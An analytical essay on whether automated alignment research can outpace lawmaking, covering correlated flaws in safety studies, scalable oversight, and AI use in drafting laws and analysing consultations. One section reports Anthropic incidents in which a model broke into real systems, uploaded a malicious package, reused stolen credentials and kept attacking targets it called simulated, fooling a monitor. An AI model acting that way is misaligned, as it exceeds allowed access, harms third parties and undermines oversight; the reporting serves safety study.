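Suppose people start out thinking that a new AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Ten studies examine it and all ten results are reassuring. Each result was certain to be reassuring if the AI is safe, and had a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is dangerous. If the results are independent, a dangerous AI would come through all ten with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that this AI is dangerous is therefore

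(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) = 1/1,025, or about 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption that would make their results reassuring whether the AI was safe or not. Bowkis and colleagues mention one candidate, the persona selection model, which is the theory that an AI's behaviour comes from a character that training has selected from the many it could play. If the theory were wrong, every study that relied on it could fail together.

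A dangerous AI can now pass either because the assumption is false (10%) or because the assumption is true and the AI gets through all ten studies by luck (90% × 1/1,024). Its total chance of passing is 0.1009, so the chance that the AI is dangerous is 0.1009/1.1009, or about 9%. That is more than 90 times the previous figure, from the same ten results.

For a probability q that the assumption is false and a number of results n, the calculation is

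r = q + (1 − q)/2ⁿ, and chance of danger = r/(1 + r)

| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Danger after 5 results | After 10 results | After 20 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 24.3% | 23.1% | 23.1% |

Automated research is best at producing more studies, but if the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, doubling the number of studies from ten to twenty reduces the danger by less than a tenth of a percentage point. One good test of the assumption itself, enough to lower that chance to 1%, would reduce the danger from 9% to about 1%.

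The example assumes that the starting odds are even, that the shared assumption is equally likely to be false for a safe AI and a dangerous one, and that the results have no other connection. The starting odds matter less than they seem to. If people start with a 10% estimate of danger instead of 50%, they end up at about 1%, which is still around a hundred times the figure for independent results.

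How the studies fail matters far more. In the example, a false assumption makes every result reassuring. If it instead made each result random, like a coin toss, ten reassuring results in a row would be very unlikely, so getting them would suggest that the studies were working. The danger would then return to about 0.1%. Shared flaws are therefore most harmful when they all make results look reassuring, and training AI to produce work that people approve of could push errors in that direction.

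Real evidence would be messier, because assumptions can be partly wrong and groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related. Engineers who assess the safety of other systems can map these connections with tools such as networks of linked probabilities, but the maps include only the connections that somebody has thought of.

### Why trial and error may come too late

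Science has progressed despite much bad judgement because later work exposes earlier mistakes. For example, Michelson and Morley's 1887 measurements and Einstein's 1905 theory led physicists to abandon the aether. Mistakes are harder to correct where hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology, but in most fields a mistake wastes money and time, and researchers can try again.

A mistake in capabilities research usually means a failed training run, but an overconfident safety assessment means releasing a misaligned AI. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this could be catastrophic before anyone finds the error, and conclude that agents have to do the difficult judgement tasks well the first time.

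That conclusion holds for the release of an AI powerful enough that its first serious failure could leave no chance to recover, but not for every kind of error. A company can repeat laboratory experiments as often as it likes, and a mistake in assessing today's models would probably show up as a limited incident. Nobody knows exactly when a model becomes that powerful, and estimating this is another part of the safety assessment.

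### Starting with what people can check

A year earlier, in an April 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had addressed the concern about judging AI-produced research. He shares much of it but thinks it applies very unevenly, and he sorts research by how people evaluate it.

Some research, including much capabilities research, is judged mainly by whether a number went up, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In most natural science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but repeated contact with data and mathematics keeps their opinions in check. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in this second group and calls it empirical. The rest is conceptual research, where people can only think and argue. His examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates, and he considers humanity's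 record in such fields much weaker.

Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how people can check it, not how much thought it took. Einstein's relativity required rethinking space and time, but astronomers could test its predictions, so Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual. Overall strategies for making AI safe would mostly count.

He would therefore automate the empirical part first and use it to prepare for the rest. Large numbers of AI researchers could test ways of judging work that people cannot judge alone, study how AI behaves on unfamiliar tasks, and examine what happens inside models. He is also hopeful because the first automated researchers need only match the best human experts, so their work is much easier to evaluate than a superintelligence's, and because companies that want AI to do biology or design products will have commercial reasons to solve similar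 evaluation problems. He accepts that they might solve them too late.

The reply is persuasive for much of alignment research, including the kinds of work in Anthropic's two experiments, but less so for the overall safety assessment. Carlsmith himself says that a safety case is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that doing this for the first trustworthy automated researcher will not take major conceptual advances, and that people could do most of the conceptual work themselves. He and Bowkis and colleagues agree that this is the hard step, but they disagree about whether people can manage it for the first automated researcher and how much empirical work will help with it later.

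### Generalisation and scalable oversight

The plan would have to rely on two methods to get from work that people can check to work they can't. One relies on generalisation, where a skill an AI learns on some tasks carries over to others. Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can mark only the first two. They could train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust its answers on level 3.

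The weakness is that level 1 can teach an AI either to give correct answers or to give answers that the markers accept. These are the same answers as long as the markers are right, so good results on level 2 cannot show which one the AI learned to give. The answers differ on level 3, where nobody can mark the work.

Bowkis and colleagues give a related example. Developers want an AI that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it on the easier task of predicting the results of existing honesty tests and hope that the skill carries over. But if those tests measure honesty poorly, the AI will have learned to predict poor measurements. AI's success at some other fuzzy tasks, such as writing, is little reassurance, because people can tell good writing from bad and can therefore train AI on it directly.

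The paper also suggests studying this with tasks that are hard for beginners to judge but easy for experts. Researchers can train an AI on the beginners' approval and have experts check whether its answers are right. Automated researchers could run many such experiments, which supports Carlsmith's order of work. However, methods that make up for the difference between beginners and experts might not work where there are no experts.

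The other method is scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. People might break a large question into smaller ones that they can answer. Or two AI systems might debate the question in front of a human judge, who ideally has to examine only the one step that decides the debate.

Breaking a safety assessment into parts leaves some that still depend on judgement. For example, experts could disagree, even after long discussion, about how much an experiment on a small model trained to misbehave reveals about a large model that was not trained that way. The method is useful as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues call it an open question how often that is true in alignment.

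Combining the parts is harder. Debate divides a claim into logical steps, so that the claim is true if every step is. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another. In the example of the ten results, a judge could evaluate every study correctly, multiply the probabilities as if they were independent, and arrive at 0.1% when the answer was 9%. According to the paper, no existing method prevents this satisfactorily.

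Carlsmith has doubts about scalable oversight. He thinks that a large team of ordinary online workers could not evaluate new research in string theory, even if they could split it into small tasks and listen to AI debates about it. He answers that the gap in expertise is much smaller when experts judge expert-level alignment work. This answer is reasonable for the first AIs in the chain, but it becomes weaker with each more capable AI.

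One proposal in the paper would save people reading time by having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies, and better predictions would indicate a better summary. But this method would also preserve a false assumption in the original research, because a summary that dropped it would predict the original conclusions less well.

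### The case against automating evaluation at all

Some sceptics go further and doubt that people can ever safely hand evaluation over to AI. AI already tests whether models break a given standard, but evaluation also includes deciding what the standard should be, such as what counts as misaligned behaviour in a situation that nobody foresaw. There is no independent set of correct answers to check those decisions against. To trust an AI to make them, people would already have to know that it was aligned, which is what they wanted the evaluation to tell them.

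A second argument is that when an AI reviewer points out a missing assumption, people can look into it, but they have no comparable way to confirm a report that nothing is missing.

Both arguments show only that some human judgement has to remain, and the sceptics claim more than that. A reviewer's clean report is useful evidence, though not proof. Suppose an AI reviewer would notice the false assumption in the ten studies half the time. If it finds no problem, the chance of danger falls from about 9% to about 5%. A second reviewer would reduce it further only if it could catch errors the first one missed, and copies of one model would probably miss the same errors. The sceptics have a stronger case about the standard itself. Somebody has to choose it, and agreement between AI systems trained in similar ways is weak evidence that they have chosen well.

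### What Anthropic's audits missed

On 9 September Anthropic (2026) published evidence that measurements can miss what matters. It analysed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the events as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real.

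Anthropic admits that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Its tests therefore shared a gap, much like the studies in the example, and more tests of the same kind would not have closed it. After an accident revealed the gap, the company built exercises of the missing kind, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs.

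Human judgement failed as well. During development, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that taught the model to accept that some tasks cannot be done. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests. Staff judged the difference to be within the normal variation between training runs, found that version more pleasant to use, and chose it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. The slightly worse results were a weak sign of the problem, and interpreting such signs is one of the fuzzy tasks on which Bowkis and colleagues expect people to go wrong.

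The analysis also provides evidence on whether AI can do the evaluating. Anthropic ran a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 on the records of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, but about half when researchers removed the model's written reasoning from the record. It had accepted the claim that everything was simulated, although Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was trying to evade oversight. People had made a similar mistake. In July the company relied largely on what the models had written about their beliefs when it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, a description it withdrew six weeks later. Other automated safeguards did better, and the company reports that its newer monitors, which can stop a model while it is working, catch such behaviour reliably.

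The new tests may also have gaps. Whenever Mythos 5 did severe harm in Anthropic's simulations, it treated the systems or people involved as fake in its reasoning. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports on a separate incident investigated by the AI Security Institute. The institute found that the model continued its attacks after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no part in the test, often while acknowledging that it could harm them.

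None of this directly tests the argument about automated research, because the audits examined a model's behaviour and not a body of AI-written papers. The incidents also show that trial and error worked here. Anthropic found the problem, published it and added new tests, and two newer models did severe harm in about a third of runs instead of 82%. Anthropic could do this because the damage was limited. The company says building tests that reliably reveal every failure before release is an unsolved problem, and it expects this to become harder as models improve.

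### How much checking at human speed

People would not have to repeat every experiment. In the example of the ten results, about 99% of the remaining danger comes from the possibility that the shared assumption is false. People would do best to spend their time checking assumptions like that one, whether the measurements capture what matters, what happens in conditions nobody has tested, and how the evidence fits together. The amount of this work depends mainly on how many separate assumptions there are and how often a new AI needs assessing, so it need not grow in proportion to the number of papers.

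Some of the checking can also happen while the research is under way. Carlsmith suggests that people could evaluate automated work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. In the first worked example, the research took 6.7 months and six months of checking brought the total to 12.7. If people did four months of that checking alongside the research, the total would be 8.7 months and the project would meet its 12-month deadline. However, the final judgement has to wait until the evidence is complete, and the main difficulty remains that people may not notice the problems that should make them step in.

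In this example, a few months of checking at human speed would shrink the asymmetry between research and lawmaking without removing it. The law took 21.3 months, so research that takes 6.7 months would still finish first unless checking added 14.6 months or more. The open-ended project, where AI sped up only half the work, took 13.2 months and would lose its lead if checking added 8.1 months.

*Could we automate AI alignment research* considers the much bolder hope that an automated researcher could do 1,000 years of work in a week. That would be impossible if people had to do even 1% of the work at their own speed, because their part alone would take ten years.

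People also have to repeat safety checks for every new AI. Suppose an overall safety assessment takes them three months and a more capable model is ready every six, so there is time to assess each one. If AI then doubles the pace of capabilities research, a new model is ready every three months, and people finish one assessment just as the next has to begin. If the pace increases further, the company must either hold models back or release them without a full assessment. Like a notice period in lawmaking, the assessment takes a fixed amount of time, and competitors who skip it gain time.

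A company can choose to wait, or a law or an agreement can make it wait. Carlsmith therefore considers restraint in developing more powerful AI extremely important even if automated alignment research succeeds. This weakens the step from the asymmetry claim to its recommendation, because alignment research may well move faster than legislation and still need legislation to protect the months people spend checking it.

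Another half-year of reading will not make a result trustworthy where people's judgement is systematically wrong or where they cannot follow the argument. In those cases the speed-up figure is not useful, because it measures how much sooner a paper is finished, not how much sooner people can safely act on its result. For that part of alignment research, the asymmetry claim fails at its fourth premise, that people can trust the work enough to use it, however fast the agents become.

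## Drafting and reviewing rules with AI in the United Arab Emirates and the United States

The asymmetry claim also requires lawmaking to stay slow when governments use AI, but some governments expect AI to speed it up. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) says AI will make its lawmaking up to 70% faster. In the United States, Virginia uses AI to look for regulations to cut, and the federal Department of Transportation plans to have AI write new ones.

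### What the UAE announced

On 14 April 2025 the UAE Cabinet approved a "regulatory intelligence ecosystem" and a new office to build it. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system will put all federal and local laws in one database and link them to court rulings, government procedures and public services. AI will track how laws affect people and the economy, follow legal developments abroad, look for gaps and contradictions, and regularly suggest changes.

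The 70% covers the time and effort spent on research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. It is the government's own figure, and the Cabinet's statement does not include a method for calculating it. The Express Tribune attributes it to officials' internal projections, which also include a 50% cut in costs.

The 70% figure is also ambiguous. If it means that laws take 70% less time, a ten-month law would take three months and lawmaking would be 3.3 times as fast. If it means that the speed of lawmaking rises by 70%, the same law would take almost six months and lawmaking would be 1.7 times as fast. According to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025), the Cabinet's secretariat told officials in May 2025 that it expected the legislative cycle to shrink "from months to weeks", which fits the larger saving better.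 By the speed-up formula, AI could save 70% of the time only if it sped up at least 70% of the work, so better drafting software could be enough only if research and drafting took up most of the process.

### How the UAE makes a federal law

At an event hosted by the Ministry of State for FNC Affairs (2020), a legislative expert described the usual procedure. The FNC is the Federal National Council, a parliament with limited powers. The last column of the table compares the expert's steps with what the government has said about its AI system.

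| Step | Who takes it | Planned role for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The Cabinet approves the project, and a committee of experts defines the problem | Finds gaps in the law and does research |
| Drafting | A technical committee sets the aims and works out the law's effects | Proposes a draft and simulates its effects |
| First approval | The Cabinet | Supplies reports to ministers |
| Debate | The Federal National Council | None announced |
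| Ratification and signature | The Supreme Council, made up of the rulers of the seven emirates, and the President | None: people approve and issue laws |
| Entry into force | Normally one month after publication | None, though a law can set another date |

The Federal National Council can amend or reject a bill, but the UAE Government's *Issuing federal laws and decrees* explains that the President may still issue the law once the Supreme Council has ratified it. When a matter is urgent and the Supreme Council is not in session, the President and Cabinet can issue a decree with the force of law, which the Supreme Council later approves or rejects. The UAE could therefore already make law very quickly before it had any AI.

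### What existed by late 2026

In January 2026 the UAE government presented a white paper at Davos, written with the technology company Presight and the consultancy PwC. It describes a "digital twin", a live virtual copy of the country's laws and their effects, on which officials could test an amendment before adopting it. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) says that people will make the decision at every critical point. One of the design principles puts coherent and clear legislation ahead of faster law, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*.

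The system was still in development in November 2026, and the 70% was still an aim, according to *Maryam Al Hammadi sets out three pillars for legislating the unknown* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM on a speech by the minister in charge. The government hopes to open the system to federal and local bodies, legislators and lawyers in 2027, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). That would be at least 20 months after the announcement. If timelines are short, a government that starts building such a system only when it needs a law may not have the system in time.

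The minister said in January that the UAE had already updated 90% of its federal legislation (WAM, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). If the country passes laws quickly in 2027, that alone will not show that AI sped up the process.

The UAE also lets companies test new technology before a law is ready. Its regulatory laboratory allows trials under government supervision when existing law blocks the technology or no law covers it. Driverless vehicles went through such trials and now operate commercially, while the Cabinet is still preparing a decision to regulate their use.

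Governments have gone further in using AI to apply rules than to write them. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, announced a project with OpenAI to convert regulations into a form that AI can check applications against. Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi, OpenAI launch world's first AI-native government initiative* reports that the first version is in use for food imports and could cut routine decisions from days to minutes. The project doesn't change the legislation. Similar software might one day help a regulator check AI companies' safety filings, but only after a law requires them.

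### Few veto points and many

Legal Cheek's *UAE turns to AI to draft the laws of the future* (2025) quotes Hesham Elrafei, who drafts laws in the UAE, contrasting the country's AI drafting plan with parliaments where laws get stuck in debate for years. But the UAE avoided most of that debate before it had AI, so the difference he describes is due more to its political system than to the software.

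Suppose a law takes six months in a country with few veto points, with five months for research and drafting and one for approvals. If AI made research and drafting ten times faster, the law would take 1.5 months, a saving of 75%. In the earlier example of a 24-month law, where drafting took three months, the same speedup would save 11%.

Even the UAE may not gain that much. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders write in Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* that "drafting is rarely the bottleneck", because amending, bargaining and agreeing take longer, even within a small ruling elite. If agreement took four of the six months, AI would cut the total by only 30%, to 4.2 months.

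Albania, by contrast, has a parliament but much less to negotiate. To join the European Union, it has to bring its national law into line with a huge body of EU law. IE University's *THE BRIEF #010 AI to draft legislation?* reports that the government is building an AI model to help with this work, which Prime Minister Edi Rama says would otherwise take an army of translators and drafters. Drafting could well be the bottleneck in Albania, since the EU settled most of the content long ago. The same might apply to AI governance. The first country to regulate a new danger has to negotiate the content, but AI could help later ones adapt the result to their own law.

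### Virginia's search for rules to cut

In July 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered all Virginia state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a start-up founded that year. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws* that the aim was to reduce regulation by one-third. The software combines statutes, regulations and court decisions. Users can ask it legal questions, analyse the wording of a law, or have it propose new text with citations. In Virginia it scans regulations and guidance documents for passages that agencies could simplify.

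McQue gives the target but no measured result. A reader comment signed by Vulcan's chief executive disputes her account of the company's other customers, denying that it works with the US Department of Education or a South Carolina campaign group. The comment doesn't challenge her description of Virginia.

Virginia's target measures how much regulation is removed, so meeting it would not show that the state makes rules faster. Calculating a speed-up would require comparing how long agencies took to review and change similar rules with and without the software. Ohio's figure has the same limit. The state began revising its administrative code with AI in 2020, and Jon Husted, then its lieutenant governor, says this removed 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation.

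AI can still save people a great deal of reading when they need to search thousands of pages. It might help AI governance more if officials used it to find existing powers of the kind LawAI examined, since they can use those without waiting for new legislation.

### Federal transport rules in 30 days

The US Department of Transportation wants to use AI to write new rules. ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six employees. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues, "We want good enough," according to meeting notes. He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, and said Google's Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write a draft.

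The department had shown the method to more than 100 employees the month before. The presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing, then asked the audience for a topic. Gemini produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency announces a planned rule. One employee said it appeared to lack the rule itself, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The department had also used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

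The 30 days end when the draft goes to the White House office that reviews regulations. The table shows what comes before and after for a federal transport rule and for a regulation that Virginia's review identifies.

| Step | Virginia | Department of Transportation |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to change | AI finds candidates and officials choose | Officials choose |
| Writing the text | AI can propose wording | AI drafts, with a target of 30 days from idea to draft |
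| Review outside the agency | Human-speed | Human-speed |
| Public comment | Human-speed notice period | Human-speed notice period, though AI can help sort the comments |
| Final decision | Officials | Officials |
| Court challenge, if any | Human-speed | Human-speed |

AI could speed up regulations more than laws, because regulations don't need a vote in the legislature. Suppose a rule takes 24 months, 12 for the first draft and 12 for everything after it. If the department meets its 30-day target for the first draft, the rule takes about 13 months, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

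Courts can also strike down a hurried rule. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a warning from Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute that a judge can reject a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if officials skip required procedures. Suppose that losing a case takes 12 months and the agency then starts again without AI, which takes another 24. If a carefully written rule never fails, the hurried rule would save time on average only if its chance of failing was less than about 31%. Nobody knows the real risk for AI-drafted rules, but settling for "good enough" is dangerous if opponents are likely to sue.

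The department also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers, after President Trump returned to office. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes an administration that is turning to AI to pursue ambitious regulatory goals while cutting its workforce. Some of the time AI saves may therefore only make up for the people who left, and fewer experts remain to check its drafts.

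The plan may not spread quickly either. The department called itself the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted its claim to be leading a federal effort, and one called it marketing.

### Chatbots in legislatures

Individual legislators can use AI without anyone's permission. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House of Representatives, told McQue that she uses chatbots to summarise bills, compare other states' laws and suggest revisions. While researching with them, she found a Californian law and based a bill on it. Vermont's legislators have no paid staff, so without AI they may have no draft at all.

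Researchers at George Mason University tested ChatGPT and Grok on the FoRGED Act, a bill to overhaul how the US military buys equipment. An expert panel that included members of the Senate Armed Services Committee reviewed the results. *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* reports that the chatbots did work that would normally take staff hours, such as comparing the bill with past reforms. They were less good at persuasion and at understanding what interest groups wanted. Negotiating a bill requires both skills, so this test suggests that AI helps least with negotiation, the slowest part of lawmaking.

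The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and flag possible attempts to obstruct a bill, so staff can compare proposals much faster than by hand. This could shorten debate in an assembly that spends weeks working through thousands of near-identical amendments. This use is an exception to the third premise of the asymmetry claim, though senators still have to vote.

### More complicated laws

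Legislators may use the time AI saves to write more detailed laws. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) argue that legislators have growing reasons to do so and that AI will remove the main obstacle, a shortage of expert staff.

One reason is mistrust between the branches of government. When one party controls Congress and the other the White House, legislators want to leave the executive little discretion, so they spell out the details. A study of US laws from 1993 to 2014 found that significant legislation was 65% more complex under divided government. Another reason is that in June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, which had given federal agencies broad power to interpret vague laws, so Congress now has to specify more itself or delegate the decision explicitly. Congress also passes so few major laws that legislators and lobbyists try to fit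 as much as they can into each one.

Human drafters usually specialise in a few subjects. AI can write about subjects as different as crop machinery and street lighting, and can work from thousands of pages at once. With AI, a small office could produce the kind of bill that once needed a large staff or a lobbyist's help. Sanders and Schneier expect this to shift power from the executive to the legislature, because more detailed laws leave fewer decisions to agencies.

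A detailed law may save an agency months of writing regulations, but it also gives legislators more provisions to argue over, so the whole process could be faster or slower. Detail also makes AI laws harder to keep current. If Congress writes a technical threshold into a law and AI progress makes it obsolete, only Congress can change the threshold, whereas an agency could have updated a regulation.

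Complexity also makes it easier to hide things. Sanders and Schneier warn of "microlegislation", the political scientist Amy McKay's term for small loopholes that benefit particular interests and that readers may not notice. AI could write many more of these loopholes.

### Errors, bias and judgement

The simplest worry is that AI makes things up. Vincent Straub, a researcher at Oxford, says that models still do this and are not reliable enough. But people make mistakes in laws too. Four badly chosen words nearly brought down the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform, in 2015. AI can also catch mistakes. In Estonia, a member of the public used it to build a tool that found flaws in gambling legislation that were costing the state about €2 million a month in lost tax.

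Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, points out that interns already write many first drafts, which senior staff and legislators then check. He is more concerned that models, because they learn from existing laws, may steer legislators towards what earlier laws did. The George Mason panel similarly feared that staff would come to prefer small adjustments to bold reforms. This would be a serious problem for laws on advanced AI, which have few precedents.

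Cary Coglianese, who teaches law at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks language models cannot provide the judgement needed to make a law effective and fair, partly because he believes they only predict plausible words. That is a weak argument now that models solve research-level mathematics. A better reason for caution is that policy judgements often have no agreed answer to check them against, so they are hard to supervise, like the overall safety assessment. Coglianese also worries that legislators will trust AI too much because it writes quickly and confidently. He suggests giving the same draft laws to trained people and to AI, and comparing which errors each finds.

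Bias can come from the user as well as the model. Priestley notes that legislators often want support for a position they already hold, and chatbots tend to agree with people. She also sees a serious risk that an AI company could shape its model's output to suit its policy interests. A legislator who asks a chatbot to help draft an AI law is using a product of the industry the law would regulate. Having someone independent check the draft takes time, as does checking AI-produced safety research.

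### Comments written by AI

Before a US agency adopts a rule, it generally has to publish the proposal and consider public comments on it. Calo fears that AI will flood this process. A chatbot can turn one objection into thousands of differently worded comments, and officials may struggle to find those from people the rule would affect.

Suppose an agency receives 2,000 comments and an official needs ten minutes to read each. Reading them all would take one person about eight weeks. If AI raises the number to 200,000, a team of 20 would need almost ten months, which is about as much time as the Department of Transportation's plan saved in the earlier example.

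Officials can use AI to sort the comments, as British ministries already do with public consultations. This works well if the 200,000 letters repeat the same 50 arguments, but it helps less if opponents use AI to produce 1,000 separate technical objections. An agency that leaves a significant objection unanswered gives its opponents grounds to sue. Answering 1,000 objections at half a day each would take 500 working days. Companies that wanted to delay an AI regulation could afford to produce that many.

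Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, suggests allowing each citizen one submission. That would limit the number of submissions, but the agency would have to verify people's identities, and a single long submission could still contain hundreds of objections. Officials could also start ignoring comments they suspect are AI-written. Calo thinks this would destroy the public's ability to take part.

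### Faster drafts or faster rules

The American and Emirati evidence shows only that AI speeds up drafting, and most of the numbers are targets or claims by people promoting the technology. A study of whether AI also brings rules into force sooner would compare the time from proposal to entry into force for AI-drafted rules and for similar rules written by people, and would count how many of each the courts strike down.

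This supports the third premise of the asymmetry claim, but only for rules whose content people still have to negotiate. AI could save much more time when a government copies an existing law, searches for powers it already has, or issues a regulation that needs no vote. In those cases, as in alignment research, the speed-up depends on how much of the work is research and writing.

Faster drafting could also matter in an emergency. If legislators were willing to move as fast as Congress did on the Patriot Act, three months of drafting would be the slowest step. A law might then pass in time only if an AI produced a sound draft in nine days, as in the first worked example.

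## Reading public consultations with AI in the United Kingdom

Public consultation, like drafting, is a slow part of policymaking that consists mostly of reading and writing. Before the British government changes a policy or introduces a bill, it often publishes its proposals with a list of questions, and anyone can send in answers over several weeks. Central government receives about 23 million answers a year, and analysing them by hand takes roughly 75,000 working days and costs around £20 million, according to Incubator for AI's *Building better government*. The Incubator is a government team that builds AI tools for officials, including one for consultations called Consult.

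Software can count multiple-choice answers in seconds, but people have to read the free-text ones. Analysts usually start with a sample, which is 100 to 200 answers under the Department for Transport's guidance, according to its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). They agree on a list of recurring themes, then read the rest and record which themes each answer mentions. This work can take months and typically uses more than half of a consultation's budget. Some transport consultations attract hundreds of thousands of responses.

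### How Consult works

Consult divides the job into steps, which DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, described in May 2025. At that time, the tool ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than those of late 2026.

1. The model adds background to each question, so that it can interpret short answers.
2. It labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It reads the answers in batches and lists the themes in each batch.
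4. It merges duplicate themes and rewords them neutrally. A consultation on advertising unhealthy food might produce "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".
5. Officials read the list with example answers, and can add, split, merge or rename themes.
6. The model goes back through every answer and assigns themes to it.
7. Officials check the assignments and correct them, and a dashboard shows how often each theme appears.

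### How well it agrees with people

The first test on a live consultation used more than 2,000 responses to the Scottish Government's plans to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as Botox. In *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), four policy experts reviewed the themes and six checked which responses were assigned to each theme. The experts left 60% of the assignments unchanged.

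The average F1 score was 0.76. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when Consult adds a wrong theme or misses a right one. If Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer and the reviewer would assign A, B and C, that answer scores 0.8.

Makinson and colleagues argue that policymakers care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts, and that Consult's errors hardly changed the rankings. But in their own example, the top two themes on the second question changed places after corrections. Consult's most common theme fell from 318 appearances to 250, while the runner-up rose from 277 to 329. Consult was also bad at detecting when a theme was missing from its list. It used the label "other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times, though they later felt that Consult's original longer list had covered most of these answers.

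A much larger test followed in the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on disability benefits. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers 87,738 answers to 17 questions, checked by 125 people. Reviewers left 73% of Consult's assignments unchanged, and the F1 score between Consult and the reviewers was 0.816. Where two people reviewed the same answers, the F1 score between them was lower, at 0.710. Consult did equally well on answers from people with and without disabilities.

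The team concludes that Consult's sorting is at least as good as a human process, but the comparison favours the tool, partly because every reviewer started from Consult's answer. Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to a response, one reviewer adds C and another adds D. Each reviewer's agreement with Consult is 0.8, but their agreement with each other is only 0.67, even though both thought Consult had missed something. The two scores also come from different phases of the test, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between them. On a separate set of responses from a campaign website, Consult's score rose from between 0.42 and 0.46 in the first phase to about 0.86 in the second. The team did not measure how well people agreed with one another in the second phase.

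The Department for Transport's own tool, CAT, went through stricter trials, in which people sorted 9,100 answers without seeing what the AI had done.

| Test | Did reviewers see the AI's sorting first? | AI and person (F1) | Two people (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish Government | Yes | 0.76 | not measured |
| Consult, Department for Work and Pensions | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| CAT, blind trials | No | 0.75 | measured differently |
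| CAT, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 | not measured |

Some of the gap between 0.75 and 0.93 is probably due to reviewers accepting what the AI suggested, but not all of it, because the two CAT tests used different questions. In the blind trials, CAT found only about 75% of the themes that people had identified. Where the department could compare CAT's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, the two were generally about the same. That is good enough for a first sorting, provided officials look for missing themes.

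### How much time it saves

In an early test reported by DSIT, Consult took 3 minutes to sort a sample that took people 6 hours, making it 120 times as fast. But few departments would rely on the output without checking it, and reviewers in the benefits consultation needed a median of 19 seconds per answer. At that rate, officials would need about 16,000 working days to check all 23 million answers a year, compared with 75,000 now. Analysis would be at most 4.6 times as fast, however quickly the AI worked.

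Checking only a sample of the answers removes most of that limit. The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies, received more than 50,000 responses in 2025. The government announcement *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking. At 19 seconds each, experts could check about 4,000 answers in that time. The Scottish reviewers also wanted to check only a share of the answers, but said they would first need more confidence in the sorting.

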